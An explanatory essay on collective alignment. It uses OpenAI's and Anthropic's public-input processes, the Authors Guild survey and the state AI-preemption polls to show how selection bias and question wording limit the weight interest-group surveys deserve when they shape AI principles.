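# How Much Weight Interest-Group Surveys Deserve When Public Input Shapes AI Values

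## How public input reaches an AI model, and where interest-group surveys come in

Collective alignment means shaping an AI model's values or rules with input from the public or from the groups the model affects. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, have both tried it. Each put questions to about a thousand people and used the answers to write or revise principles for a model.

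An interest-group survey is one run or paid for by an organisation with a stake in the answer. For example, a writers' union might ask its members whether AI companies should need permission to train on their books, or a trade association might hire a polling firm to ask the public whether copyright law holds back innovation. Such surveys can reach people who are rare in a general sample, since a thousand randomly chosen adults will include very few professional illustrators. But the organisations behind them would like a particular result. How much weight these surveys deserve depends partly on where they enter the making of a model, and so on how a model gets its values.

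### Ratings and written principles

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but it will continue racist text as readily as a recipe, so developers train it further to correct this. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) explains that nobody can write down good conversational behaviour as a formula for a computer to maximise, so people have to judge the model's answers instead.

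The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and human raters rank them. The developer uses these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. The chatbot thus picks up the raters' tastes, which is why *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the outcome as alignment to the preferences of a group of annotators. If 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like gentle ones, a single reward model will tend to make the chatbot blunter for everybody. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of a dataset of people's preferences about chatbots, calls this an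 "illusion of consensus".

Developers can also train on written principles. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles (the constitution), and a model compares possible answers using instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model's choices then replace much of the human rating used in RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this has a democratic advantage, because outsiders can read and dispute a list of principles far more easily than thousands of choices by anonymous crowdworkers. OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI trains on it through deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons through the rules before it answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes this technique as Constitutional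 AI plus chain of thought.

AI models fairly often fail to follow their written principles. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. An organisation that gets a sentence into such a document has made a real gain, but it has not yet changed how the model behaves in every conversation.

### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and the rest in Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

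OpenAI showed participants prompts on which reasonable people might differ about the ideal answer, and did not ask them to read the Model Spec. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release of data from the same survey, gives examples. In one, a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four candidate answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and could add their own.

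The participants had not reviewed OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec. To compare their rankings with it, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

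OpenAI points out that the ranker was previously trained on data about human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec. Some of the 80% agreement with the crowd may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec itself.

OpenAI then turned the gaps into proposals in two ways. In an automated loop, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes to the Spec, and re-ran the ranker to see which drafts brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other process, a researcher read the participants' rankings and reasons, wrote proposals by hand, and used a model to check whether the reasons supported them. The researcher caught things the automated loop missed, such as the value participants would place on noticing an indirect hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask the participants in either process whether they wanted the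 changes it had inferred from their answers.

Staff reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey could not have detected. The resulting changes were modest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, gives the old and new wording of one adopted change. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group. The new text refers to content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that the permission applies regardless of topic, politician or party. That language appears in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) attribute several other improvements in the September 2025 edition to the same process.

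OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. Many participants favoured political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. A large share wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed pending more research and product work. Both restrictions remained in the October edition, the first at the "root" level, which no user or developer can override, and the second at the "system" level just below it. OpenAI had warned that changes were less likely at higher levels. The political clarification was added to a root-level section, but it spelled out an existing permission.

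The refusals have a reasonable defence, because participants judged one conversation at a time. Someone may prefer the tailored speech in a single chat and still be appalled by ten million tailored speeches in the week before an election, but the exercise covered only the single chat. Any survey that presents a choice without its consequences can have the same limitation, whoever pays for it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

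In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that designs ways for the public to steer technology, had run a different kind of process, in which the public wrote the principles as well as judging them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in enough detail to follow a statement from a participant's submission to the trained model.

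Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matching the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. The company had no category for race. The researchers screened out people who had never come across generative AI, because pilots without that filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and required each person to cast 30 votes before adding their own statements. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

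Moderation cut the statements to 275. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything that a constitution could not bring about, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Then they had to decide which of the 275 the public could be said to want. A simple count of "agree" votes would let a large bloc outvote a small one every time, so they used a measure from Polis called group-aware consensus. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters, the opinion groups. For a statement *s* and the set of opinion groups *G*, the score is

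$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

that is, the estimated share of each group that agrees, multiplied together. There were two groups. A statement with 90% support in one and 80% in the other scores 0.72. One with 95% and 40% scores 0.38, and it scores 0.38 even if the first group is five times the size of the second, because the formula takes no account of how large a group is.

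The cut-off fell at 0.723, so the statement with 90 and 80 percent agreement would have narrowly missed it. The cut-off had no democratic meaning, because it depended on the length of Anthropic's own constitution. That document contained 95 distinct ideas, and to keep the training comparable, the team took statements from the top of the list until they also had 95. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, more of the public's statements would have been included.

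The team merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain weight merely because several people had submitted it. They then reworded each statement as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Finally, they trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other using Anthropic's.

About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a standard social bias test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The two models scored almost the same in general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). On a test of how closely a model's opinions resemble those of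 Americans, the public model scored 2 to 3 points lower for every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution, so the link between a given principle and a given behaviour is a plausible inference.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the procedure is a kind of majority rule, since the winning principles govern the model even for users who rejected them. The multiplication softens this, because a statement that one opinion group dislikes will fail. But it protects only the groups that the clustering finds. A minority whose members are scattered across both clusters, as disabled people might well be, depends on the goodwill of everyone else, which was present in this case.

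### Where organised groups come in

In both processes, the organisers recruited individuals and asked for their own views. Interest groups produce three other kinds of input. In a member survey, an organisation questions its own members or followers. In a commissioned public poll, it questions the general public, usually through a polling firm. The third kind comes through open consultations, in which a government or company invites views from anyone, as the British government did on copyright and AI. A campaign group can urge its supporters to respond, often with a suggested text. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control of AI depends on who takes part at which stage, which decisions are open, and how input becomes influence. The route by which input arrives matters for all three.

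Interest-group surveys can come in as cited evidence. For example, staff revising a rule on imitating a living artist's style may look for signs of what artists and the public think, and find a union's member survey and a trade body's poll. OpenAI's internal review already took in considerations from outside its own dataset, so that review is an obvious place for such findings. Staff at that stage need not have met any respondents, and they can easily copy a percentage into an internal memo without its sponsor or question wording.

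Public input can also arrive as stakeholder comment. In 2026 Anthropic described conversations with philosophers, clergy, lawyers, writers, psychologists and civic leaders, and spoke of learning from "their communities and their organizations". It hopes these conversations may inform Claude's constitution. A union official in such a conversation might bring the same member survey, but here she would use it to support her claim to speak for the membership. A bundle of campaign responses can offer similar support by showing that people cared enough to write.

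Lastly, an organisation can get its supporters to take part in the process. The organisers of the Polis exercise and OpenAI's survey chose whom to recruit, which left little room for this. A process that anyone may join is more exposed. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns of Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many participants, and calls for robust verification. Verification catches fake accounts, but it would not filter out four thousand real photographers who have all read the same email from their association, and it is far from clear that it should.

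Under group-aware consensus, a bloc that votes distinctively enough to form its own cluster can block a statement. If only 30% of the bloc agrees with it, the statement's score cannot rise above 0.30, however popular it is elsewhere. But the bloc cannot get its demands adopted by itself, because with a cut-off of 0.723 a statement needs at least 72.3% support in every group. Submitting the same demand two hundred times would not help, since the organisers remove and merge duplicates.

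In *CoVal*, Hitzig and colleagues instead score an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The fourth root limits the effect of headcount, since sixteen times as many raters only doubles the weight if the average stays the same, but an organised group with strong views can still shift the average. If 16 people give a criterion an average of +2, its weight is 4. If 16 mobilised supporters then join and all rate it +10, the average rises to 6 and the weight to about 14. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the condensed version of their data, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt, often reflects the dominant perspectives in their pool.

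### What developers have said about weighing it

That formula applies to OpenAI's own participants. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published any rule on how much weight to give surveys by outside organisations.

The companies' publications describe who decides and what they take into account. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 exercise, *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience" for the views of 1,000 Americans, meaning it would consider and respond to the results. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. It says changes usually come from public feedback, problems that staff notice in development and testing, revisions of safety policy, and new products. A union's survey would presumably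 count as public feedback, as would a single user's complaint. Parekh (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s ‘Trillion AIs’ Future, as Anthropic Goes Public* that the company revised the Spec again in late October 2026.

Anthropic drew on outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy when it wrote its current constitution, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. That document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. A survey result can change fewer separate sentences in a text like this, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it changed any.

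*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that attempts to democratise alignment do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted. OpenAI's 2025 changes count somewhat against this conclusion, since public answers altered a document that the company trains on. But the changes were minor, and the company made every decision in the process.

### Sampling error and bias

With no rule to go by, a developer's staff may fall back on the one measure of reliability that polls commonly carry, the margin of error. It answers a narrow question. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a poll in which half of the voters surveyed said that AI is moving too fast. If a pollster draws *n* people at random and a share *p* of them gives some answer, the 95% margin of error is approximately

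$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a result of 50% from 1,000 people, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the poll many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would be within 3.1 points of the true figure. This variation between samples is called sampling error. It shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and surveying 10,000 people reduces the margin to 1 point.

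The margin of error grows when the analyst looks at only part of the sample. Among 100 respondents from a single profession, the margin around an estimate of 50% is nearly 10 percentage points. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works, makes the related point that any claim to represent people's preferences has to state whose preferences it means, because a national average and a subgroup estimate are different quantities even when both come from the same survey.

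The margin-of-error formula assumes that chance alone decided who answered. If a union's members are evenly split on a strict consent rule, but those in favour are twice as likely to return the questionnaire, the expected result is 67% in favour. With 1,000 replies, the formula gives a margin of 2.9 points, or a range of about 64% to 70%, which is far from the true figure of 50%. With 10,000 replies, the range narrows to between 66% and 68%, but the estimate is expected to be just as far from the truth. This is selection bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not. A slanted question causes a similar problem because every respondent reads the same wording, so its effect doesn't show up as variation between answers.

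OpenAI treated sampling error and selection bias separately in its own survey. The error bars on its agreement figures are 95% intervals from a bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times from random redraws of the existing data. OpenAI lists selection bias among the survey's limitations and names the English-reading requirement as one cause. Because the bootstrap redraws only from data already collected, it cannot account for people who were excluded because they could not read English.

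## Who answers: members, volunteers and the people left out

In late 2023 the Authors Guild, which represents published writers in the United States, surveyed authors about training AI on books. More than 2,400 replied, and 96% said that developers should have to get the writer's consent and pay. Only 3% thought it was fine for AI to use their books without consent or payment, and 1% did not know. The Guild thought this was very likely the highest level of agreement in its 111-year history. The usual formula gives a margin of error below one percentage point.

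That margin would be meaningful if the Guild had drawn its respondents at random, but nothing in its announcement suggests that it did. The announcement omits how many people the Guild invited, how it reached them and the exact dates of the survey. Even the year has to be inferred from a mention of an earlier survey published in May 2023. It is also unclear how many respondents belonged to the Guild. In its annual report for 2023, the Authors Guild (2024) described surveying "our members and other writers" about AI. If it had invited only its members, who then numbered just over 14,000, the 2,400 replies would be a response rate of about 17%, but the unknown number of outsiders makes the rate impossible to calculate.

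According to the same report, the Guild also spent 2023 lobbying Congress to make AI companies seek permission and pay for creators' works, and sent the companies' leaders an open letter with more than 16,000 signatures. In September it sued OpenAI. This campaign probably affected which writers opened a message from the Guild about AI, though it doesn't make their answers insincere.

A writer could be counted in the 96% only if the Guild could reach her, usually because she had joined, and she then chose to answer. Either of these steps alone could have skewed the result.

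### Who joins

Most American writers don't belong to the Guild. Draft2Digital, which distributes self-published books, says its worldwide community includes over 300,000 independent authors and small presses, more than twenty times the Guild's membership in 2023. To reach more writers for a survey of authors' incomes that year, the Guild worked with 36 other organisations, including Penguin Random House and the book distributor Ingram, and 5,699 authors replied. The announcement of the AI survey doesn't mention any such partners.

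A narrow reach does no harm if the people who join think like the people who don't. Claassen and Nicholson (2013), in *Extreme Voices*, tested this for ten American interest groups. They compared members with non-members who had a stake in the same issue, a wider set of people that political scientists call an issue public, rather than only with the general public, because gun owners would differ from everybody else on guns anyway. They compared members of the National Rifle Association (NRA) with other gun owners; members of AARP, an association for older people, with other people over 50; and members of veterans' organisations with other people who had served.

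Most of the data came from a 2006 national survey of 36,500 adults. For the NRA, Claassen and Nicholson used a 2004 telephone survey of about 81,000. They put each policy question on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most liberal answer, and averaged the scores. Six of the comparisons looked like this:

| Group and issue | Members | Non-members with the same stake | Rest of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
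| Trade unions, minimum wage | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| AARP, privatising Social Security | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Veterans of Foreign Wars, Iraq War | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Sierra Club, global warming | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| NRA, gun control | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| National Right to Life, abortion | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The stakes in the second column of scores are having a job, being over 50, military service, being liberal, owning a gun, and being a born-again Christian or Catholic. Members differed significantly from non-members in all thirteen comparisons that Claassen and Nicholson made. In six of the ten cases where the scale had a neutral midpoint, the average member and the average non-member were on opposite sides of it. In the other four, both were on the same side, but the average member was further from the midpoint.

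Two groups can be on opposite sides of an issue and still differ very little. The Veterans of Foreign Wars scored 0.45, and other people with military service scored 0.51. The gap on abortion was much larger, at 34 points, and a politician who relied on National Right to Life to learn what Catholics and born-again Christians wanted would have been badly misled.

The size of the gap depended on why people join. Claassen and Nicholson estimated how much membership changed the chance of giving the most liberal or most conservative answer, after adjusting for 23 characteristics, including party, ideology, age, income and religion. Membership added 3 percentage points for unions, 8 for AARP, 19 for the Sierra Club, and 31 for the Christian Coalition, whose members were compared with other frequent churchgoers. People join the Sierra Club and the Christian Coalition mainly to express a political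 view, whereas AARP attracts members with practical benefits and some unions can make joining a condition of the job.

The adjusted figures help explain the gap, but the unadjusted ones matter more to anyone reading a group's survey. Claassen and Nicholson observe that a legislator listening to group members is unlikely to apply statistical controls. A developer's staff are unlikely to apply them either. Much of the unadjusted gap came from like-minded people choosing the same groups. Members also tended to have unusual views on issues their group did not work on, which suggests they had those views before they joined, although Claassen and Nicholson could not rule out persuasion.

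The Guild probably falls somewhere in the middle. It handled 1,756 legal queries from members in 2023, and a novelist who wants a lawyer to look over her contract may have no opinion about AI. But 2,906 people, about a fifth of the membership, joined that year, while the Guild was campaigning on AI more visibly than on almost anything else. This is guesswork, since Claassen and Nicholson studied no writers' organisation and did not claim that their ten groups were typical. They also identified members through general surveys rather than the groups' own questionnaires, so the gaps in the table reflect only who joins and exclude any further bias from who chooses to answer.

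### Who replies

Even when the organiser of such a survey publishes enough to calculate a response rate, the rate is low. Brand, Carrera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI*, report that the academic publisher MIT Press asked about 6,000 of its authors for their views on AI training in late 2024, and just over 850, or 14%, replied. Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025), in *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, surveyed members of the Australian Society of Authors and received 419 replies. They report that three quarters of the respondents were female and 27% were 65 or older, but they do not give the number of members invited. The society encouraged its members to take part, and there were three $200 prizes, which were sensible because they gave writers who don't care about AI some reason to respond.

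Few respondents in any of these surveys approved of unpaid or unregulated use. In the Guild's survey, 3% accepted the use of their books without consent or payment. Among MIT Press authors, 3% accepted entirely unregulated use, and another 3% would accept it if the model credited them. In Australia, about 4% thought training without compensation was fair. The results differ more on licensing. Half of the MIT Press authors were open to it under certain conditions. In the Guild's survey, 38% were willing if they could control the use of their work in outputs and earn extra from it, 33% were unwilling, and 29% did not know. In Australia, 79% would not allow the use of their existing work at any price.

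The spread on licensing cannot be due only to differences in who responded, because the organisers also offered different conditions. The agreement on the first point is somewhat less reassuring than it looks. All three surveys reached volunteers through an organisation that earns its income from books or authors, and comparing the surveys would not reveal a bias they share.

Different kinds of writers may have answered the Authors Guild's two surveys. *Survey Reveals 90 Percent of Writers Believe Authors Should Be Compensated* reports that 23% of some 1,700 writers in the May 2023 survey used generative AI as part of their writing process. In the later survey, with about 700 more respondents, only 13% did. Many authors may have tried ChatGPT and dropped it within a few months, but it seems at least as likely that the second survey drew in more people who avoid AI. The Guild concluded that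 authors' views had "solidified" as they learned more about the technology, but a change in who answered could produce the same pattern.

The mix of AI experience in a sample affects the result because experience with AI is correlated with opinions about training. Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) describes a survey in which almost all writers who did not use AI were concerned about tools trained on copyrighted text, compared with 61% of advanced users. Suppose that 98% of all writers other than advanced users are concerned. Without any writer changing their opinion, a sample with one advanced user in twenty would show 96% concern, and a sample with one in three would show 86%.

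### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact way to describe how much damage this does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the difference between a survey's average and the true average of the population is always the product of three numbers:

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

Here *f* is the share of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of views. For a yes-or-no question, σ equals √(*p*(1−*p*)), where *p* is the true share who say yes. It is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees.

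The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between answering the survey and holding the view. To calculate it, one would list everyone in the population, record in one column whether each person answered (1 or 0) and in another whether they hold the view, and correlate the two columns. If supporters are more likely to answer, ρ is positive and the survey overstates support. Under random sampling ρ stays close to zero, typically around 1/√*N* for a population of *N* people.

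The formula holds however people came to answer, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. But it assumes that respondents gave their real views, so it leaves out the effect of a slanted question.

In an invented case, 2,000 of 100,000 writers answer a survey, and ρ is 0.05. Then *f* is 0.02 and √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 7. If the writers are evenly split, the error is 0.05 × 7 × 0.5 = 0.175, so the survey shows 67.5% support when true support is 50%.

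Meng also works out how large a random sample would have the same typical error:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}=\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{1}{0.0025}\approx 8$$

The 2,000 answers measure writers' support for the rule about as accurately as a random sample of eight writers would.

A correlation of 0.05 is small, but it is far larger than the ρ of around 0.003 that random sampling would usually give in a population of 100,000. Ordinary behaviour can produce the larger figure. Of the 2,000 replies, 1,350 come from the 50,000 supporters and 650 from the 50,000 opponents, so 2.7% of one side answered and 1.3% of the other. The organiser sees only the replies and cannot tell that supporters were about twice as likely to answer.

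Extra replies do not remove this kind of bias, so a large number of respondents is little reassurance. *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, in Publishers Weekly, covers a survey of 13,574 members of Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, and the same caution applies even at that size. Open consultations, with their template responses, are even harder to assess because *f* has no clear meaning without a defined population.

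### When a biased survey still gets the majority right

All this might seem to dispose of the Guild's 96%, but it doesn't. Keep the invented population of 100,000, the 2,000 answers and the ρ of 0.05, and suppose that the survey reports 96% support. The true share *p* then has to satisfy

$$p+0.35\sqrt{p(1-p)}=0.96$$

which gives about 83%. The survey is 13 points too high, and a large majority still holds the view. The error is smaller than 17.5 points because σ shrinks as opinion becomes more one-sided.

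If supporters are *r* times as likely as opponents to answer, the reported odds of support are *r* times the true odds. A reported result of 96% means odds of 24 to 1, so the true odds are 24/*r* to 1. The table applies this correction to reported results of 96% and 60%.

| How many times as likely supporters are to answer | True support if the survey reports 96% | True support if the survey reports 60% |
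|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 96% | 60% |
| 2 | 92% | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 71% | 13% |
| 24 | 50% | 6% |

If authors were evenly split on whether they wanted consent and payment, those who did would have to be 24 times as likely to answer as those who did not to produce the Guild's 96%, which is hard to believe. A 60% result would require supporters to be only one and a half times as likely to answer, which is very plausible.

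Selection bias could change the Guild's licensing figures much more than its headline finding. If authors who refuse to license their work were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the reported 38% willing, 33% unwilling and 29% unsure would correspond to a true split of about 46%, 20% and 35%. If willing authors were twice as likely to answer instead, the true split would be about 23%, 41% and 36%. So a developer can reasonably conclude from this survey that most authors want to be asked and paid, at least as far as selection bias is concerned, but cannot tell whether more would accept or refuse a licence.

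### The vaccine surveys

Nobody knows ρ for a survey of opinion, because that would require knowing the true answer. Vaccination is a rare case where official records provide that answer. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with records of first doses of the COVID-19 vaccine.

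Facebook ran the largest of the three surveys with the research group Delphi, inviting people through their Facebook feeds and collecting about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey contacted households by text message and email and got about 75,000 responses per wave. The third survey, by the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos, got only about 1,000 per wave. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none.

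By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points and the Household Pulse survey overestimated it by 14. The small Axios-Ipsos survey was about 4 points too high, and its 95% confidence interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were so narrow that they had practically no chance of containing the true rate. By Meng's measure, its 250,000 weekly responses in April were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. If the true rate is 60%, a survey will be 17 points too high when vaccinated people are just a little over twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people. The surveys' sponsors had no stake in exaggerating vaccination, and they had far more money and expertise than a writers' association.

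*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same problem in India, where the international version of the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points, while a survey about a tenth of its size overestimated it by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 German surveys, whose median error was 9.8 points among people aged 18 to 59. Most of the clear misses were overestimates, but five were underestimates, so selection does not always bias results in the expected direction. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure.

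In *Big data, big problems* (2021), researchers on the Facebook survey objected to the comparison. They replied that they designed the survey to pick up trends quickly and in small areas, not to estimate a national percentage, and that Meng's framework cannot judge whether a survey suits that purpose. This defence is fair in principle, because if the same kinds of people answer every time, the bias may largely cancel when one wave is subtracted from another. Bradley and colleagues found that it did not cancel here, because the error grew over the spring and both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising. The surveys' ranking of the states was poor in March and fairly good by May. Treating the Guild's two surveys as a trend raises the same difficulty, and the fall in AI use between them is a reason to doubt that the same kinds of writers answered both times.

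Bradley and colleagues also point out that a survey can lose its representativeness at any stage, and that an early loss may cause a larger error because the population is larger at that point. This matters for the two filters, membership and reply. If Guild members were a fair cross-section of writers and the bias came only from who replied, the relevant population would be the 14,000 members instead of the 100,000 writers in the invented example. With 2,000 replies and the same ρ of 0.05, the error on an evenly split question would be about 6 points instead of 17.5.

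### Why weighting does not fix it

Analysts usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it. If young people make up half of the population but only a fifth of the replies, the analyst counts each young person's reply more heavily, so that young people account for half of the weighted total. Pollsters do this routinely, and a group may cite it in a press release as a guarantee of quality.

Weighting works when the people in each category who answer have similar views to those who don't. Suppose half of all writers are under 50, half of each age group supports a strict consent rule, and 80% of the replies come from the older group. The analyst gives each younger reply four times the weight of an older one, so the ages now match. But if supporters in both groups were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, 67% of the replies in each group are in favour, and any weighting by age will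 show 67% support instead of the true 50%.

Weighting by age would have removed the error if supporters had replied more often only because they were older. That is plausible for a survey about gardening, but much less so when an organisation asks about an issue it campaigns on, because people who are angry about AI have a reason to fill in a questionnaire about it.

In late March 2021, people with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of American adults but only 14% of the Household Pulse's respondents. The Census Bureau's weights corrected this exactly and also balanced race, age and sex, yet the survey's estimate was still 14 points too high in May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted a wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as crudely as the Facebook survey. This added about one point of error, making the estimate 2 points too high, while the Facebook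 survey's was 11 points too high at the same time. Most of Axios-Ipsos's advantage therefore came from how Ipsos had recruited people.

A writers' organisation could try weighting responses by something more closely related to opinions about AI, such as whether the respondent uses it. That would probably help, but the organisation would need to know what share of all writers use AI, and the obvious sources are other voluntary surveys. Liang and colleagues found that 18% of respondents to the Australian survey had used AI in their professional work, but those respondents were also volunteers. And among writers who never use AI, the angriest may still be the most likely to reply.

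Weighted polls sometimes come with an "effective sample size", which can make them look more reliable than they are. The usual version accounts for the extra random variation that unequal weights cause. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, it does not account for the selection bias that remains after weighting. A survey of 2,400 people might have an effective sample size of 1,800 by this measure but be only as accurate as a random sample of eight people by Meng's.

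The polling centre AP-NORC found a way round the problem for vaccines. From June 2021 it weighted its COVID-19 surveys to the official vaccination figures, so that the share of vaccinated people in its results matched those figures. It could do this because health departments count injections, but no one keeps an equivalent count of how many writers want AI companies to ask them first.

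## How question wording can produce opposite majorities

The wording of a question can push people towards one answer, so even a survey of every writer in the country could give a misleading result. In November 2025, two American organisations polled voters on whether federal law should override state laws on AI, and each announced a large majority for its own side.

### Two polls on state AI laws

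Lawyers call this kind of override preemption. A ten-year ban on state AI regulation passed the House of Representatives in May 2025, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. By November the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, was interested in adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

For the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, the survey company YouGov asked voters whether they supported Congress using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Of those surveyed, 57% opposed this, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. The institute promotes marriage and family life, and its scholars had criticised the earlier ban for leaving children exposed to predatory uses of AI.

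The opposite result comes from TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025). TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, hired the polling firm Morning Consult, which questioned 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November. Of these voters, 71% preferred "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and 29% preferred "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". When the poll offered the same choice again near the end of the questionnaire, 75% chose the national policy.

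A third poll makes it unlikely that the two pollsters simply reached different kinds of people. Morning Consult conducted the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. It questioned 1,800 registered voters in mid-December 2025, less than four weeks after its poll for TechNet. This time, 57% said that states should be able to pass AI laws, 24% said that states should be prohibited from doing so, and 18% were not sure. The two Morning Consult samples were very similar. In each, 44% had voted for Donald Trump, and the samples differed by no more than two or three points in age, education and party. Between the two polls, President Trump signed an executive order restricting state AI laws. This may have changed some minds, but most of the reversal must come from the questions.

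### What each question bundled in

| | Institute for Family Studies | TechNet |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to state laws | Congress blocks them | Not stated |
| What replaces them | Not stated | A single national policy |
| The alternative | Opposing the provision | All 50 states mandating their own policies |
| Extra element | A military spending bill | None in the question, but earlier questions raised foreign competition |
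| "Not sure" option | Yes | No |
| Result | 57% opposed, 19% in favour | 71% for a national policy, 29% for state policies |

An earlier poll suggests that few people opposed the provision in the first poll only because it was part of a defence bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports a June survey that asked 763 voters about legislation to block state AI regulation for ten years, without mentioning the military. It found 55% opposed, 18% in favour and 27% unsure, almost the same as in November. The comparison is rough because the ten-year limit may have put people off as much as the defence bill did. The headline of the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) leaves out the defence bill, but the similar results make it less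 misleading than it looks.

A more serious gap is that the institute did not say in either question whether a federal law would replace the state ones. Respondents who assumed there would be no AI rules at all could easily oppose the provision while favouring national rules. "Block" accurately describes preemption, but it also conveys what states would lose without mentioning what anyone might gain.

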